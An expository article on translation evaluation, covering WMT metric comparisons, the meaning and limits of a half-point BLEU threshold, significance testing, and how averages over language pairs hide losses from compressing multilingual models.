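*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs. To test how well each metric ranked translation systems, the study checked, for every pair of systems, whether the metric's scores favoured one over the other as confidently as the human ratings did. Perfect agreement would give 1. A control metric that used only the source text, and so could not tell the systems apart, got 0.51. The study also measured agreement on individual passages, which were mostly longer than a sentence. *Hy-MT3*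 reproduces the official 2026 results for eight language pairs. The table shows both years.

| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Passages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | not listed | not listed |
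| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |

In 2025 BLEU beat COMET-22 on both measures. When Lavie and colleagues averaged the two measures and sorted the metrics into 25 groups by statistical significance, BLEU was in the fifth group and COMET-22 in the eighth. GPT-4.1 was far better than either at ranking systems but worse on single passages. The organisers called it surprising that the older metrics did so well. They suggested that the texts were harder and longer than in earlier years and the languages more varied, but they did not establish the cause.

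The 2025 ranking of systems used averaged passage scores, which Lavie and colleagues admit is technically wrong for BLEU. When they repeated the comparison with a simpler measure that needs no such averaging, BLEU scored 0.767 instead of 0.770, so the averaging hardly affected the result.

BLEU ranked translation systems better than COMET-22 partly because some developers had tuned their systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, which inflated those systems' scores. Lavie and colleagues therefore ran the test again with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 then ranked the systems as well as BLEU did, rising from 0.709 to 0.770 while BLEU stayed at 0.769.

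Poor references also harmed BLEU more than they harmed most other metrics. In three language pairs, including English to Russian, human raters placed the reference translation in the middle of the field, below several machine translations. BLEU's agreement with the raters was 0.151 lower on these pairs than on pairs with excellent references, compared with drops of 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. When machines translate better than the person who wrote the reference, a translation's resemblance to that reference is no longer good evidence of its quality.

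By 2026, language-model judges led on both measures, with a small advantage over spBLEU for ranking systems (0.924 against 0.885) and a large one for single passages (0.736 against 0.566). WMT had changed its measure for passages in the meantime, which may account for part of the judges' improvement. The references also differed. According to WMT26 (2026), they were to come from edited or automatically selected machine translations.

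*Hy-MT3* reports the 2026 results without plain BLEU, although WMT26 had listed it among the planned baselines for scoring. The closest available indication of its standing is spBLEU, which ranked just below COMET-22 and well above several newer learned metrics.

Researchers still report BLEU, but no longer in every paper. *Evaluating Small Language Models for English-to-Portuguese Translation* uses it with chrF and BERTScore to test how compression affects a model. *Hy-MT3* relies on language-model judges for its main results on translation quality, arguing that strong models now score so close together that older metrics, including learned ones, don't separate them well.

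### Problems that a better metric does not remove

Replacing BLEU with a learned metric does not guarantee that small changes in meaning will affect the score more than trivial ones. Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, tested this by taking sentences without closing punctuation, such as headlines, and adding a single punctuation mark to the end of each. The original sentence served as the reference, so any fall in the score came from the added mark.

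Adding a full stop to English sentences lowered BLEU by 9.1 points. The drop is large because the sentences are short. In a perfect 12-token output, one extra token at the end reduces the score from 100 to 91.2, almost as much as changing Smith to Jones. COMET, which gave a perfect match 125.3, fell by 6.8 for a full stop and 18.2 for a question mark. A larger penalty for a question mark is reasonable, because it can turn a statement into a question, but the penalty for a full stop is harder to defend. chrF moved by only 0.4.

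Jwalapuram also found real translations in which COMET penalised punctuation more than a wrong word. Adding a full stop to "Deauthorize your e-book reader" lowered the score by 1.9 points, while changing "lets" to "makes" in "Elon Musk lets Tesla shares rise" lowered it by 0.8. This is one pair of short examples, but the measurements on whole test sets show the same pattern. A significance test would not catch the problem, since the unaltered text scores higher every time. Jwalapuram notes that others, including Reiter in 2018, had already described weaknesses in BLEU, and concludes that the learned metrics have robustness problems too.

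Learned metrics also become less reliable when developers use them to improve the system they are measuring. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (October 2025), Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues studied a translation model that generates 20 candidates for each sentence and uses a metric to choose one. In the baseline, the model produced its most likely next word at each step. The results for English to Chinese were as follows.

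| How the model produced its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next word | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET chose among 20 candidates | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT chose among 20 candidates | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

When COMET or BLEURT, another learned metric, was used to choose the output, that metric's score rose, while BLEU and chrF fell by around four points. The translations may not have got worse, because human readers in earlier studies often preferred output chosen this way. But a developer can't tell from these scores how much of the gain in COMET is real. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings on other data and found that it overrated the output it had been used to select.

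Using a different learned metric for the final evaluation only partly solves the problem, because these metrics share training data and designs, and therefore errors. In the same experiment, selection by BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences, though less strongly. Language-model judges had the same weakness. When one judge chose the Chinese to English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, by the organisers of WMT's 2025 competition, warns that automatic scores might favour systems that select their output in this way.

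A learned metric can also score very poor output too highly. In 2025, Knowles and colleagues used several metrics to score Japanese-to-Chinese output from barely trained systems. One metric scored almost unreadable text about as highly as the best entries in the competition. BLEU would score such text near zero.

Lavie and colleagues tested a more practical case, whether raters and automatic methods could find translations that human raters had scored below 10 out of 100, often because the system had used the wrong language, dialect or script. Their detection score combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were in fact bad. For English to Bhojpuri, a second human rater scored 78%, the judge Claude 4 61%, BLEU 39% and COMET-22 30%. For English to Serbian, the second rater scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, BLEU 18% and COMET-22 42%. Whether BLEU or COMET-22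 is better at finding bad translations thus depends on the language pair, and in both pairs all three automatic methods missed errors that a person would catch.

Some translation errors only show up when sentences are read together. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) altered translations so that each sentence still looked acceptable but no longer fitted its neighbours. In one French example, they changed the pronoun for Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schroeder to the feminine "elles". None of the eight metrics they tested reliably measured whether a document was coherent. Scoring longer passages gave the metrics more context but also diluted the errors. Windows of about three sentences worked best.

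Dilution also affects metrics that judge each sentence well. A good judge would penalise a missing "not" far more than BLEU does, but developers seldom read its scores for individual sentences. *Hy-MT3* reports a score of 92.40 for the largest Tencent model on one test set, which averages two judges' scores over all 1,056 translation directions among 33 languages. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu et al., 2026) proposes adjusting metrics so that their scores follow the same distribution in every language. That would make such averages fairer, but a serious error in one sentence would still barely change the mean.

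## Why half a point is used as a threshold, and what it detects

When BLEU falls by 0.3 points after an update, the translations may have got worse, or the test set may happen to contain a few sentences that suit the old version better. Many developers use a half-point threshold, treating any change under 0.5 as no real change. A researcher may use it to decide that a gain is too small to claim as an improvement. After compressing or retraining a working system, a developer may also take a fall below the threshold to mean that nothing went wrong.

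The threshold should be high when it is used to claim an improvement, to avoid false claims, but low when it is used to check for damage before a system is released. A researcher who ignores a gain of 0.4 points at worst misses a small result, but a developer who ignores a fall of 0.4 may pass a fault on to users. So even if half a point were the right threshold for claiming improvements, that would not justify using it to detect damage.

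### Where the number comes from

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) surveyed 769 conference papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric or human evaluation. The share of papers that used a statistical significance test to check whether score differences could be due to chance peaked at 65% in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016. Most authors judged a difference by its size and called it "small", "large" or "significant", although the field had not agreed on what those words meant.

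Marie and colleagues think this agreement is an illusion. They don't mention a half-point rule. As an example of a gap that most papers would accept as evidence, they give the 1.1 points between two Japanese-to-English systems at WMT 2020. Even that gap was misleading, because human judges gave first place to the system that came second on BLEU.

The top four Chinese to English systems in the same competition were closer together, within 0.3 BLEU points of each other, so they would count as equal under the half-point threshold. Human judges ranked one of the four first among all systems for that language pair, although its BLEU score was 0.3 points below the highest. Its chrF score was also significantly higher than those of two of the other three.

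The rules of thumb researchers have described are higher than half a point. *Single training runs and estimates of variance*, a blog post from December 2020, describes a common belief that a gain of 1 point is significant. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, examined a similar belief about 2 points, which they suggest may go back to Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*. Koehn found that 300 sentences were enough for a test set to favour the same system as a very large one if the true difference was at least 2 or 3 points. That result concerns whether a BLEU difference would recur on more text, not whether a reader would notice it, though people have since used it that way.

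Half a point is best regarded as a convention, and none of these works sets it as a standard. Similar conventions exist for absolute scores. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, required a BLEU of 30 and a chrF++ of 45 before counting a commercial translation service as usable for a language. They called these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and checked them with a small human evaluation, which broadly supported them but suggested that the BLEU threshold might be too strict.

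### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample of the sentences a system might have to translate. Another sample of the same kind of text would give a slightly different score, and this variation is called sampling error. Papineni and colleagues measured it in their original experiment by splitting the 500 Chinese sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and scoring each block separately. Machines B and C had the closest scores, with the following results on today's scale:

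| | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 block scores | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Standard deviation of the block scores | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The standard deviation shows how far the block scores typically lie from their average. A score for all 500 sentences varies less, because high and low blocks offset each other. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 20, the number of blocks, gives a standard error of 0.56 points for machine B and 0.45 for machine C. On this test set, chance typically moves a single system's score by about half a point, and a 95% range extends about one point either way.

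If the two machines' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.56² + 0.45²), or 0.72 points, and the observed difference of 0.9 would be weak evidence that machine C was better. But both machines translated the same sentences, and a block that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Papineni and colleagues therefore compared the machines block by block. They reported a t-statistic of 3.4, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error must be 0.9/3.4, or about 0.26 points.

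These results come from rounded figures, so the difference between the two averages could be anything from 0.8 to 1.0 points, which puts its standard error between 0.23 and 0.30.

Papineni and colleagues counted a t-statistic of 1.7 or more as significant. On their test set, a difference of about 0.45 points would have just reached that threshold. Half a point is therefore a fair estimate of the smallest difference between two separate systems that a test set of 500 sentences can detect. This makes the half-point convention look less arbitrary, though it may not have come from such a calculation.

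The limit also depends on the test set and the systems. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences, so quadrupling the test set to 2,000 sentences would halve it from 0.26 to 0.13 points. It shrinks further when the two systems are versions of one another, because sentences that both translate identically contribute nothing to the difference. With two close versions and a large test set, a change well under half a point can be far larger than chance would explain.

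### Two tests for a difference

Since version 2.0, SacreBLEU has included two significance tests, paired bootstrap resampling and paired approximate randomisation. Both use the whole test set instead of small blocks. Textbook tests cannot be applied directly to BLEU, because the score is not an average of sentence scores, so SacreBLEU's tests recalculate BLEU many times on rearranged data. Each yields a p-value, which is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

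Koehn's 2004 paper made the paired bootstrap popular in translation research. It works as follows.

1. Score both systems on the full test set and note the difference.
2. Draw sentences at random from the test set until the new set is as large as the original. Put each sentence back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Score both systems on the new set and note the difference. Both systems get the same sentences, which is why the test is called paired.
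4. Repeat the drawing and scoring 1,000 times, which is SacreBLEU's default.

Koehn then counted how often each system won. If the system with the lower real score wins fewer than 5% of the draws, the difference is significant. *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2014) describes another way to get a p-value, which simulates the case where the systems are equally good. This method subtracts the average of the 1,000 differences from each of them, so that they centre on zero, then counts how many are at least as large as the real difference in either direction.

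Approximate randomisation starts from a different idea. If two systems are equally good, it should not matter which of them produced which translation.

1. Score both systems on the full test set and note the difference.
2. Toss a coin for each sentence. On heads, swap the two systems' translations of it.
3. Score the two mixed sets and note the difference.
4. Repeat the swapping and scoring 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the real one.

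SacreBLEU's documentation shows both tests applied to two English-to-German systems from WMT's 2017 competition, which scored 26.6 and 26.7. The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.31 and randomisation gives 0.81. Neither is significant, but the two values are surprisingly far apart. Graham and colleagues found almost no difference between the tests on systems from WMT's 2012 competition.

The gap could come from an error that Graham and colleagues found in an earlier description of the bootstrap. That version dropped the minus signs from the differences before subtracting their average, which in effect made the test one-sided and its p-values too low. By a normal approximation, the error would turn a p-value of 0.81 into about 0.30, close to what SacreBLEU's bootstrap reports. If this is the cause, a bootstrap p-value just under 0.05 would not be significant in a proper two-sided test, and randomisation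 is the safer choice.

Graham and colleagues also compared the results of three significance tests with human judgements. With BLEU, all three tests gave the same results at the 0.05 level. These matched the human judgements for 53 of 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems (80%), but for only 34 of 55 pairs of English-to-Spanish systems (62%), which is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The choice of test therefore mattered much less than how well BLEU reflected translation quality.

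### Luck in training

Both tests account for the choice of test sentences, but a neural network's score also depends on chance during training. A number called the random seed determines the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the training data. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post, compares two models that differed only in their seed, and the paired bootstrap favoured one of them with a p-value of 0.03. That model may well have been better on that kind of text, but if a developer had also added a layer to it, the test would have seemed to show that the layer helped.

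The size of this effect depends on the language pair. *Single training runs and estimates of variance* (2020) reports results from three training runs of the same multilingual model. The standard deviation between runs was well below 1 point for language pairs in the training data, but thirty times larger for zero-shot pairs, which had no examples in the training data. A half-point threshold would constantly flag zero-shot pairs after retraining, even if the developer had changed only the seed.

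The post recommends training several models with different seeds and comparing any gain with the spread in their scores. This takes a lot of compute, but a developer who only compresses an existing model can skip it, because there is no new training run to vary.

### Agreement with human judges

A difference in BLEU that is unlikely to be due to chance can still be too small for a reader to notice. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems, covering 94 languages. They estimated how often the system with the higher BLEU score also had the higher human rating, for score differences of various sizes.

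| Difference in BLEU | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.52 | 55% |
| 1.06 | 65% |
| 1.79 | 75% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

When two systems differed by half a BLEU point, the higher-scoring one was better only slightly more often than expected by chance. That rate stayed below 90% even for differences as large as 6 points. A developer therefore has little reason to conclude that a new version is worse because its score fell by 0.5, or that it is as good as the old one because its score fell by only 0.4.

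The figures in the table are less exact than they look because they come from a smooth curve that Kocmi and colleagues fitted to noisy data. The curve's formula sets its value at zero difference to half its maximum. BLEU's maximum is below 90%, so the curve starts below 45%, although BLEU should agree with the judges about half the time when the score difference is negligible. The true agreement at half a point may therefore be a little higher than 55%. At larger differences the curve may overstate agreement, since the unsmoothed data reached 80% only at about 3.5 points.

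BLEU's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on what kind of systems were compared. When one system was a new version of the other, a gain of 2 points matched the human ranking about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems from different teams. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU to compare unrelated systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave similar advice in 2006, with far less data.

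The 55% agreement at half a point is an average over both kinds of comparison, so it is probably higher for two versions of one system. But the versions in this dataset were attempts to improve a baseline. If most of them were better, BLEU would agree with the judges on most gains even if it were poor at detecting losses. The 90% figure may therefore not apply when BLEU falls after a change meant to save money, such as compression.

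Over all system pairs, BLEU agreed with the judges 73.9% of the time for evaluations from 2019 to 2021, but only 61.3% for those from 2022 and 2023. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because newer systems are closer in quality and later test sets cover more subjects, and that a change in the rating method may also have contributed. Almost none of the systems used large language models, so the thresholds may need recalibrating for current systems.

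### Significant to BLEU, significant to people

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) tested 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 competition, checking each pair for a significant difference in BLEU and for one in human ratings. The two tests often gave different results.

When BLEU showed no significant difference, human judges still found one system significantly better in half of the pairs, sometimes by a large margin. When BLEU showed a significant difference of under 3 points, they found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even when the BLEU difference was between 3 and 5 points, the two systems were of similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs.

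Mathur and colleagues considered reviewers who use BLEU to decide which papers to accept. The threshold would have to be very large to keep out meaningless gains, but so low to let through every good idea that it would exclude almost nothing. A developer who uses BLEU to detect losses of quality faces a similar tradeoff, because an alarm that only goes off for real losses will miss many of them, and one that catches them all will go off after nearly every update.

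Lo and colleagues used WMT data from 2019 to 2022 to estimate how likely human judges were to see a significant difference between two systems, given their difference in BLEU. The probability was 56% at 2 points, 70% at 5 points and 91% at 10 points. Kocmi and colleagues found 77% agreement at 2 points, but they only required the judges to prefer the system with the higher BLEU score, by any margin. Reiter (2020), in *small differences in bleu are meaningless*, also estimates that a difference of about 10 points is needed for 95% confidence that users would see an improvement.

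These thresholds are high partly because WMT mostly compares unrelated systems, for which BLEU works worst, so they are too strict for comparing two versions of one system. How much the thresholds vary is more useful to developers. For an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings, Lo and colleagues found that BLEU had to differ by 8.0 points for translations into English, but by 3.6 for a group of languages that includes Czech, German and French. In the 2022 data, the required difference was 10 points for news and 23 for online shopping texts. A half-point threshold therefore does not represent the same loss of quality for every language pair or kind of text.

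### False alarms and missed falls

Any fixed threshold can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed or miss a real fall. The table gives estimates of how often each error occurs when the alarm is set to go off at a BLEU drop of half a point or more. The estimates use the standard error of 0.26 points for 500 sentences and assume that errors follow a normal distribution. The true fall is the drop that would be measured on an unlimited supply of similar sentences.

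| Sentences in the test set | Standard error | False alarms | Missed true falls of 0.3 | Missed true falls of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.52 | 17% | 65% | 17% |
| 500 | 0.26 | 3% | 78% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | under 0.01% | 94% | under 0.01% |

With 500 sentences or more, a half-point threshold works well for detecting a true fall of a full point. It misses a true fall of exactly 0.5 half the time, whatever the size of the test set. It misses a true fall of 0.3 more often as the test set grows, because a more precise measurement is more likely to land near 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the developer ignores it.

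The table covers only sampling error. A false alarm can also occur when BLEU really falls but the translations have not got worse. There may be examples in the data of Bansal and colleagues, who scored Google's translation service on the same 2,100 English sentences in 2023 and 2025. Of the 30 target languages and dialects with BLEU scores in both years, 16 changed by less than half a point and nine rose by more. The other five, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Nepali and Pashto, fell by between 0.7 and 2.5 points.

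In all five languages, COMET rose over the same period, and chrF++ changed by less than half a point. With so many sentences, the falls in BLEU are unlikely to be due to chance. The service may have started choosing words that differ more often from the references. Without human ratings this remains a guess, and Bansal and colleagues warn that COMET does not support many of the smaller languages well.

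Unlike a fixed threshold, a significance test adapts to the size of the test set. With 2,000 sentences and the standard error in the table, a paired test would detect a true fall of 0.3 about 64% of the time, while the half-point alarm would detect it 6% of the time. But with enough sentences, almost any difference becomes significant. Kocmi and colleagues showed this by drawing larger and larger test sets for the same pairs of systems. The score difference stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling. They recommend looking at both the score difference and the p-value.

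### Why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that an update did no harm. The test starts from the assumption that the systems are equivalent and only measures the evidence against it. With 500 sentences, it would detect a true fall of 0.3 points only about 21% of the time and return "not significant" the other 79%.

The result also depends on the metric. In SacreBLEU's documentation, the two systems that scored 26.6 and 26.7 in BLEU scored 55.9 and 56.3 in chrF, and both tests found the chrF difference significant. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have had no reason to think the two systems differed.

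Significance tests are particularly weak when an update affects only a few sentences. Suppose a new version translates five sentences worse and all the others identically. In approximate randomisation, only swaps of those five sentences can change the scores, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The score difference is as large as the observed one only if all five sentences are swapped or none are, which is 2 of the 32 combinations. The p-value is about 0.06, so the fall in score is not significant, however bad the five translations are.

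In an extreme case, Marie and colleagues took the Japanese to English system that the judges had ranked first and replaced its last translation with one token repeated 10,000 times, to imitate a fault that a system might develop on very long inputs. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was still not significant in a paired bootstrap test. About 37% of bootstrap samples leave out any given sentence, and in those samples the two outputs were identical. When they deleted the last translation instead, BLEU stayed at 25.5, so neither a significance test nor a half-point alarm would have detected the missing sentence.

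Researchers have made the same mistake when trying to show that machines translate as well as people. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) points out that researchers had not considered statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, in earlier evaluations of this kind. If a study is too small, almost any two systems will appear tied.

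A developer who hopes to show that little has changed can learn more from a confidence interval. Suppose that BLEU falls by 0.2 points on 500 sentences, with a standard error of 0.26. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3, so the true fall could easily exceed half a point. If the same fall were measured on 2,000 sentences, the interval would run from a fall of about 0.45 to a gain of about 0.05. The developer could then rule out a half-point fall in BLEU for that kind of text, but not a serious error in a handful of sentences.

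## How an average over language pairs hides a fall in one pair

When a multilingual model covers dozens or thousands of language pairs, developers often look only at the unweighted average score over all the pairs they tested, and apply the half-point threshold to that. A large fall in one pair then hardly changes the average.

### How far one pair can move the average

If the score for one of K language pairs falls by d points and the others stay the same, the average falls by d/K. That pair's score has to fall by K/2 points to lower the average by half a point.

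| Pairs in the average | Fall in one pair needed to lower the average by 0.5 | Effect on the average of a 5-point fall in one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.005 |

Many pairs score below 50. The online service that Post scored in 2018 got 20.1 from English into Czech. If a pair at that level dropped to zero, an average over 41 pairs would fall by less than half a point.

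Faults often affect a whole language instead of a single pair, but an average can still hide them. A model that translates between all of its N languages covers N(N − 1) pairs, and N − 1 of them have any given language as the target. If the scores for those pairs all fall by d points, the average falls by d/N. M2M-100 has 100 languages, so 99 of its 9,900 pairs would each have to lose 50 points to lower the average by half a point. The model could stop translating into one of its languages altogether, by accident or by design, without triggering an alarm set at a half-point drop.

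### What averaging does to a significance test

A significance test on the average can miss a fall in one language pair, even though it has no fixed threshold for score changes, because averaging reduces the effect of that fall faster than it reduces random error.

If the errors in K language pairs are independent, averaging over the pairs weakens the evidence of a fall in one pair by a factor of √K. Let σ be the standard error of the measured change in each pair. A fall of d points in one pair is d/σ standard errors in that pair. In the average, the fall shrinks to d/K and the standard error to σ/√K, so the fall is only d/(σ√K) standard errors.

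If one of 30 language pairs falls by 5 points and each pair's score has a standard error of 0.3, the fall is 16.7 standard errors in that pair and 3.0 in the average. The average moves by only 0.17 points, too little to trigger an alarm set at half a point, but a significance test on the average would still detect the fall. A fall of 3 points is 10 standard errors in its own pair but 1.8 in the average, which is not significant at the usual level.

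These figures are optimistic because the errors are seldom independent. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), a study of compressed language models, makes the same assumption when it puts error bars on averages over four or five languages. But FLORES has the same sentences in every language. If it happens to contain a few sentences that the new version handles badly, several pairs may fall together. When the errors of any two pairs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is

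σ · √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

In the example with 30 pairs, a correlation of 0.2 between the pairs' errors would raise the standard error of the average from 0.055 to 0.14. The 5-point fall in one pair lowers the average by 0.17 points, which would then be 1.2 standard errors, so a significance test on the average would miss it.

An average score is a poor check for a loss in one pair, but a reasonable one for a small loss in every pair. If all 30 pairs fall by 0.2 points and the errors are independent, the fall is 0.7 standard errors in each pair and 3.7 in the average.

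### Compressing a 100-language model

Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, measured both kinds of damage in the largest version of M2M-100, which has 12 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a network learns in training, and they take up most of its memory. The team compressed the model in two ways, without retraining it afterwards. Quantisation stored numbers less precisely, as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals. Pruning set the smallest 30% or 45% of the weights in each layer to zero.

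The evaluation of the models on FLORES-101 included only the language pairs on which the original model scored above 12 spBLEU, which left 3,763 of roughly 10,000 pairs.

| Model | Memory | Average spBLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 22.44 | |
| Quantised | 25% | 22.31 | −0.13 |
| 30% pruned | 70% | 20.95 | −1.49 |
| 45% pruned | 55% | 15.12 | −7.32 |

The quantised model is a quarter of the size of the original, and its average score is only 0.13 points lower. Over 3,763 language pairs, that is a net loss of about 490 points, and the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed. The average would be the same if every pair had lost 0.13 points, or if 49 pairs had lost 10 points each and the rest had not changed. In fact, some pairs' scores fell sharply and others improved.

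Mohammadshahi and colleagues list the language pairs that both quantisation and pruning affected most. The biggest losses include Catalan to Cebuano, Latvian to Igbo, Arabic to Igbo, Danish to Xhosa and French to Zulu. The biggest gains include Latvian to Vietnamese, Bulgarian to Latvian and Arabic to Urdu. These five losses are all in translation into an African or Philippine language, so a developer who checked only a few large European languages would have missed them.

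The amount of training data explains part of the pattern. After 30% pruning, pairs with less data lost a larger share of their score, and having little data for the target language mattered more than having little for the source language. Quantisation caused much smaller losses in every data category, so even averages by category would have hidden the pairs it damaged most.

The paper also describes the average fall of the 30% pruned model as slight, but at 1.49 points it is about three times the half-point threshold, so an alarm on the average would have caught it. The evidence that an average can look harmless while individual pairs fall therefore comes from the quantised model.

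The cutoff of 12 spBLEU removed most of the model's language pairs, including those it already translated worst. Keeping them might have revealed more damage, but each of their scores could have fallen by at most 12 points, and a fall in any other pair would have changed the average less.

### Wrong languages and invented content

To see what had gone wrong, Mohammadshahi and colleagues looked for individual sentences whose chrF score had fallen by more than 50 points. The quantised model had 268 such sentences out of roughly three million translations, the 30% pruned model had 1,521, and the 45% pruned model had 10,314. They then used a language identification program to check whether each translation was in the right language.

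| Model | Sentences with a severe fall | Wrong language before compression | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 268 | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| 30% pruned | 1,521 | 5.9% | 13.7% |
| 45% pruned | 10,314 | 6.4% | 30.3% |

These percentages apply only to the sentences that collapsed. For the quantised model, 17.5% is about 47 sentences. The figures for the original model are probably too high, because its translations of these sentences scored at least 50 in chrF, which is unlikely for text in the wrong language. The program may have confused closely related languages.

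Other translations were in the right language but had little to do with the source. One Asturian sentence was about how to describe traffic flow. The original model translated it correctly, but the 30% pruned model produced a fluent English sentence about a place's earliest inhabitants.

The team measured such invented content indirectly, through the model's attention, the weight it gives to each source word as it writes each word of the translation. The output words that rely on one source word normally stand close together, but in invented text, words from all over the output tend to rely on the same few source words. Among the collapsed sentences that were in the right language, this scatter was 1.96 times as large in the quantised model as in the original, and about three times as large in the pruned models. This fits the examples, but counting the invented sentences would need human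 readers.

Compression also repaired some translations. Given an Afrikaans sentence about railway sleepers, the original model wrote a list of vegetables, while the pruned model translated it properly. With the quantised model, chrF rose by more than 50 points for 308 sentences and fell by more than 50 for 268. Mohammadshahi and colleagues think the original model had memorised badly matched sentence pairs from its training data and compression erased some of them. In the average, a repaired sentence in one language offsets a ruined one in another, though they affect different readers.

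### Bias that the average score does not follow

English says "the doctor" for a man or a woman, while many languages have to choose a form. Mohammadshahi and colleagues used a test in which a pronoun elsewhere in the English sentence settles the matter, and scored how well each model got men and women right. Their bias measure is

ψ = (m − f) / (m + f)

where m and f are the accuracy scores (F1, which combines precision and recall) for men and for women. A model that scores 70 for men and 50 for women has a ψ of 20/120, or 16.7%. Zero means equal accuracy.

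| Model | Average of ten languages | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4% | 13.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 29.1% |
| Quantised | 18.2% | 15.4% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 32.7% |
| 30% pruned | 21.7% | 29.0% | 13.2% | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| 45% pruned | 29.0% | 38.4% | 22.1% | 22.5% | 30.3% |

With 30% of the weights removed, the average bias score rose by about 4 percentage points, but the bias in French and German more than doubled. According to the paper, spBLEU for these two languages barely changed. Averaging bias scores hides differences between languages, just as averaging BLEU scores does.

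Quantisation had little effect on gender bias, but the quantised model did worse on a second test, which measured how often it chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, for example by treating a "shot" of whisky as a gunshot. The combined error measure over five target languages rose from 72.4 to 74.0 after quantisation and stayed at 72.4 after 30% pruning, even though quantisation had lowered spBLEU by 0.13 points and pruning had lowered it by 1.49. The differences in error are small and may be partly due to chance, but they give no reason to treat a steady BLEU average as evidence that the rate of such errors is unchanged.

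### Compressed language models

General-purpose language models now do much of the translation that M2M-100 was built for, and developers usually quantise them further, to 4 bits per weight or fewer. The simplest method divides the range from zero to the largest weight in a group into equal steps and rounds every weight to the nearest step. Four bits allow seven steps on each side of zero. If the largest weight is 0.7, each step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3.

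Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five such models on translation between English and 55 other languages or dialects and scored the results with COMET. The table shows the scores for translation into English by Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, before and after compression to 4 bits by four common methods.

| Source language | Original | AWQ | BnB | GGUF | AutoRound |
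|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 81.6 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| Japanese | 79.3 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 77.7 |
| Bengali | 72.2 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Malayalam | 71.8 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

French changed by at most 0.6 points, while Bengali fell by up to 11.2 and Malayalam by up to 9.7. With the BnB method, Bengali and Malayalam lost a combined 17.4 points, which would lower an average over all 55 languages by 0.32.

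The damage was inconsistent. AutoRound was the worst method for Bengali and the second best for Malayalam. In a separate experiment, the 4-bit GGUF version lowered chrF for Bengali to English from 32.6 to 18.7 and left French unchanged. Yet a 2-bit version of the same model scored 34.3 for Bengali, above the original. Marie and Fujita do not explain this reversal, and they caution that their COMET scores come from single runs. Still, a developer cannot assume that lighter compression will preserve translation quality for a language because heavier compression did.

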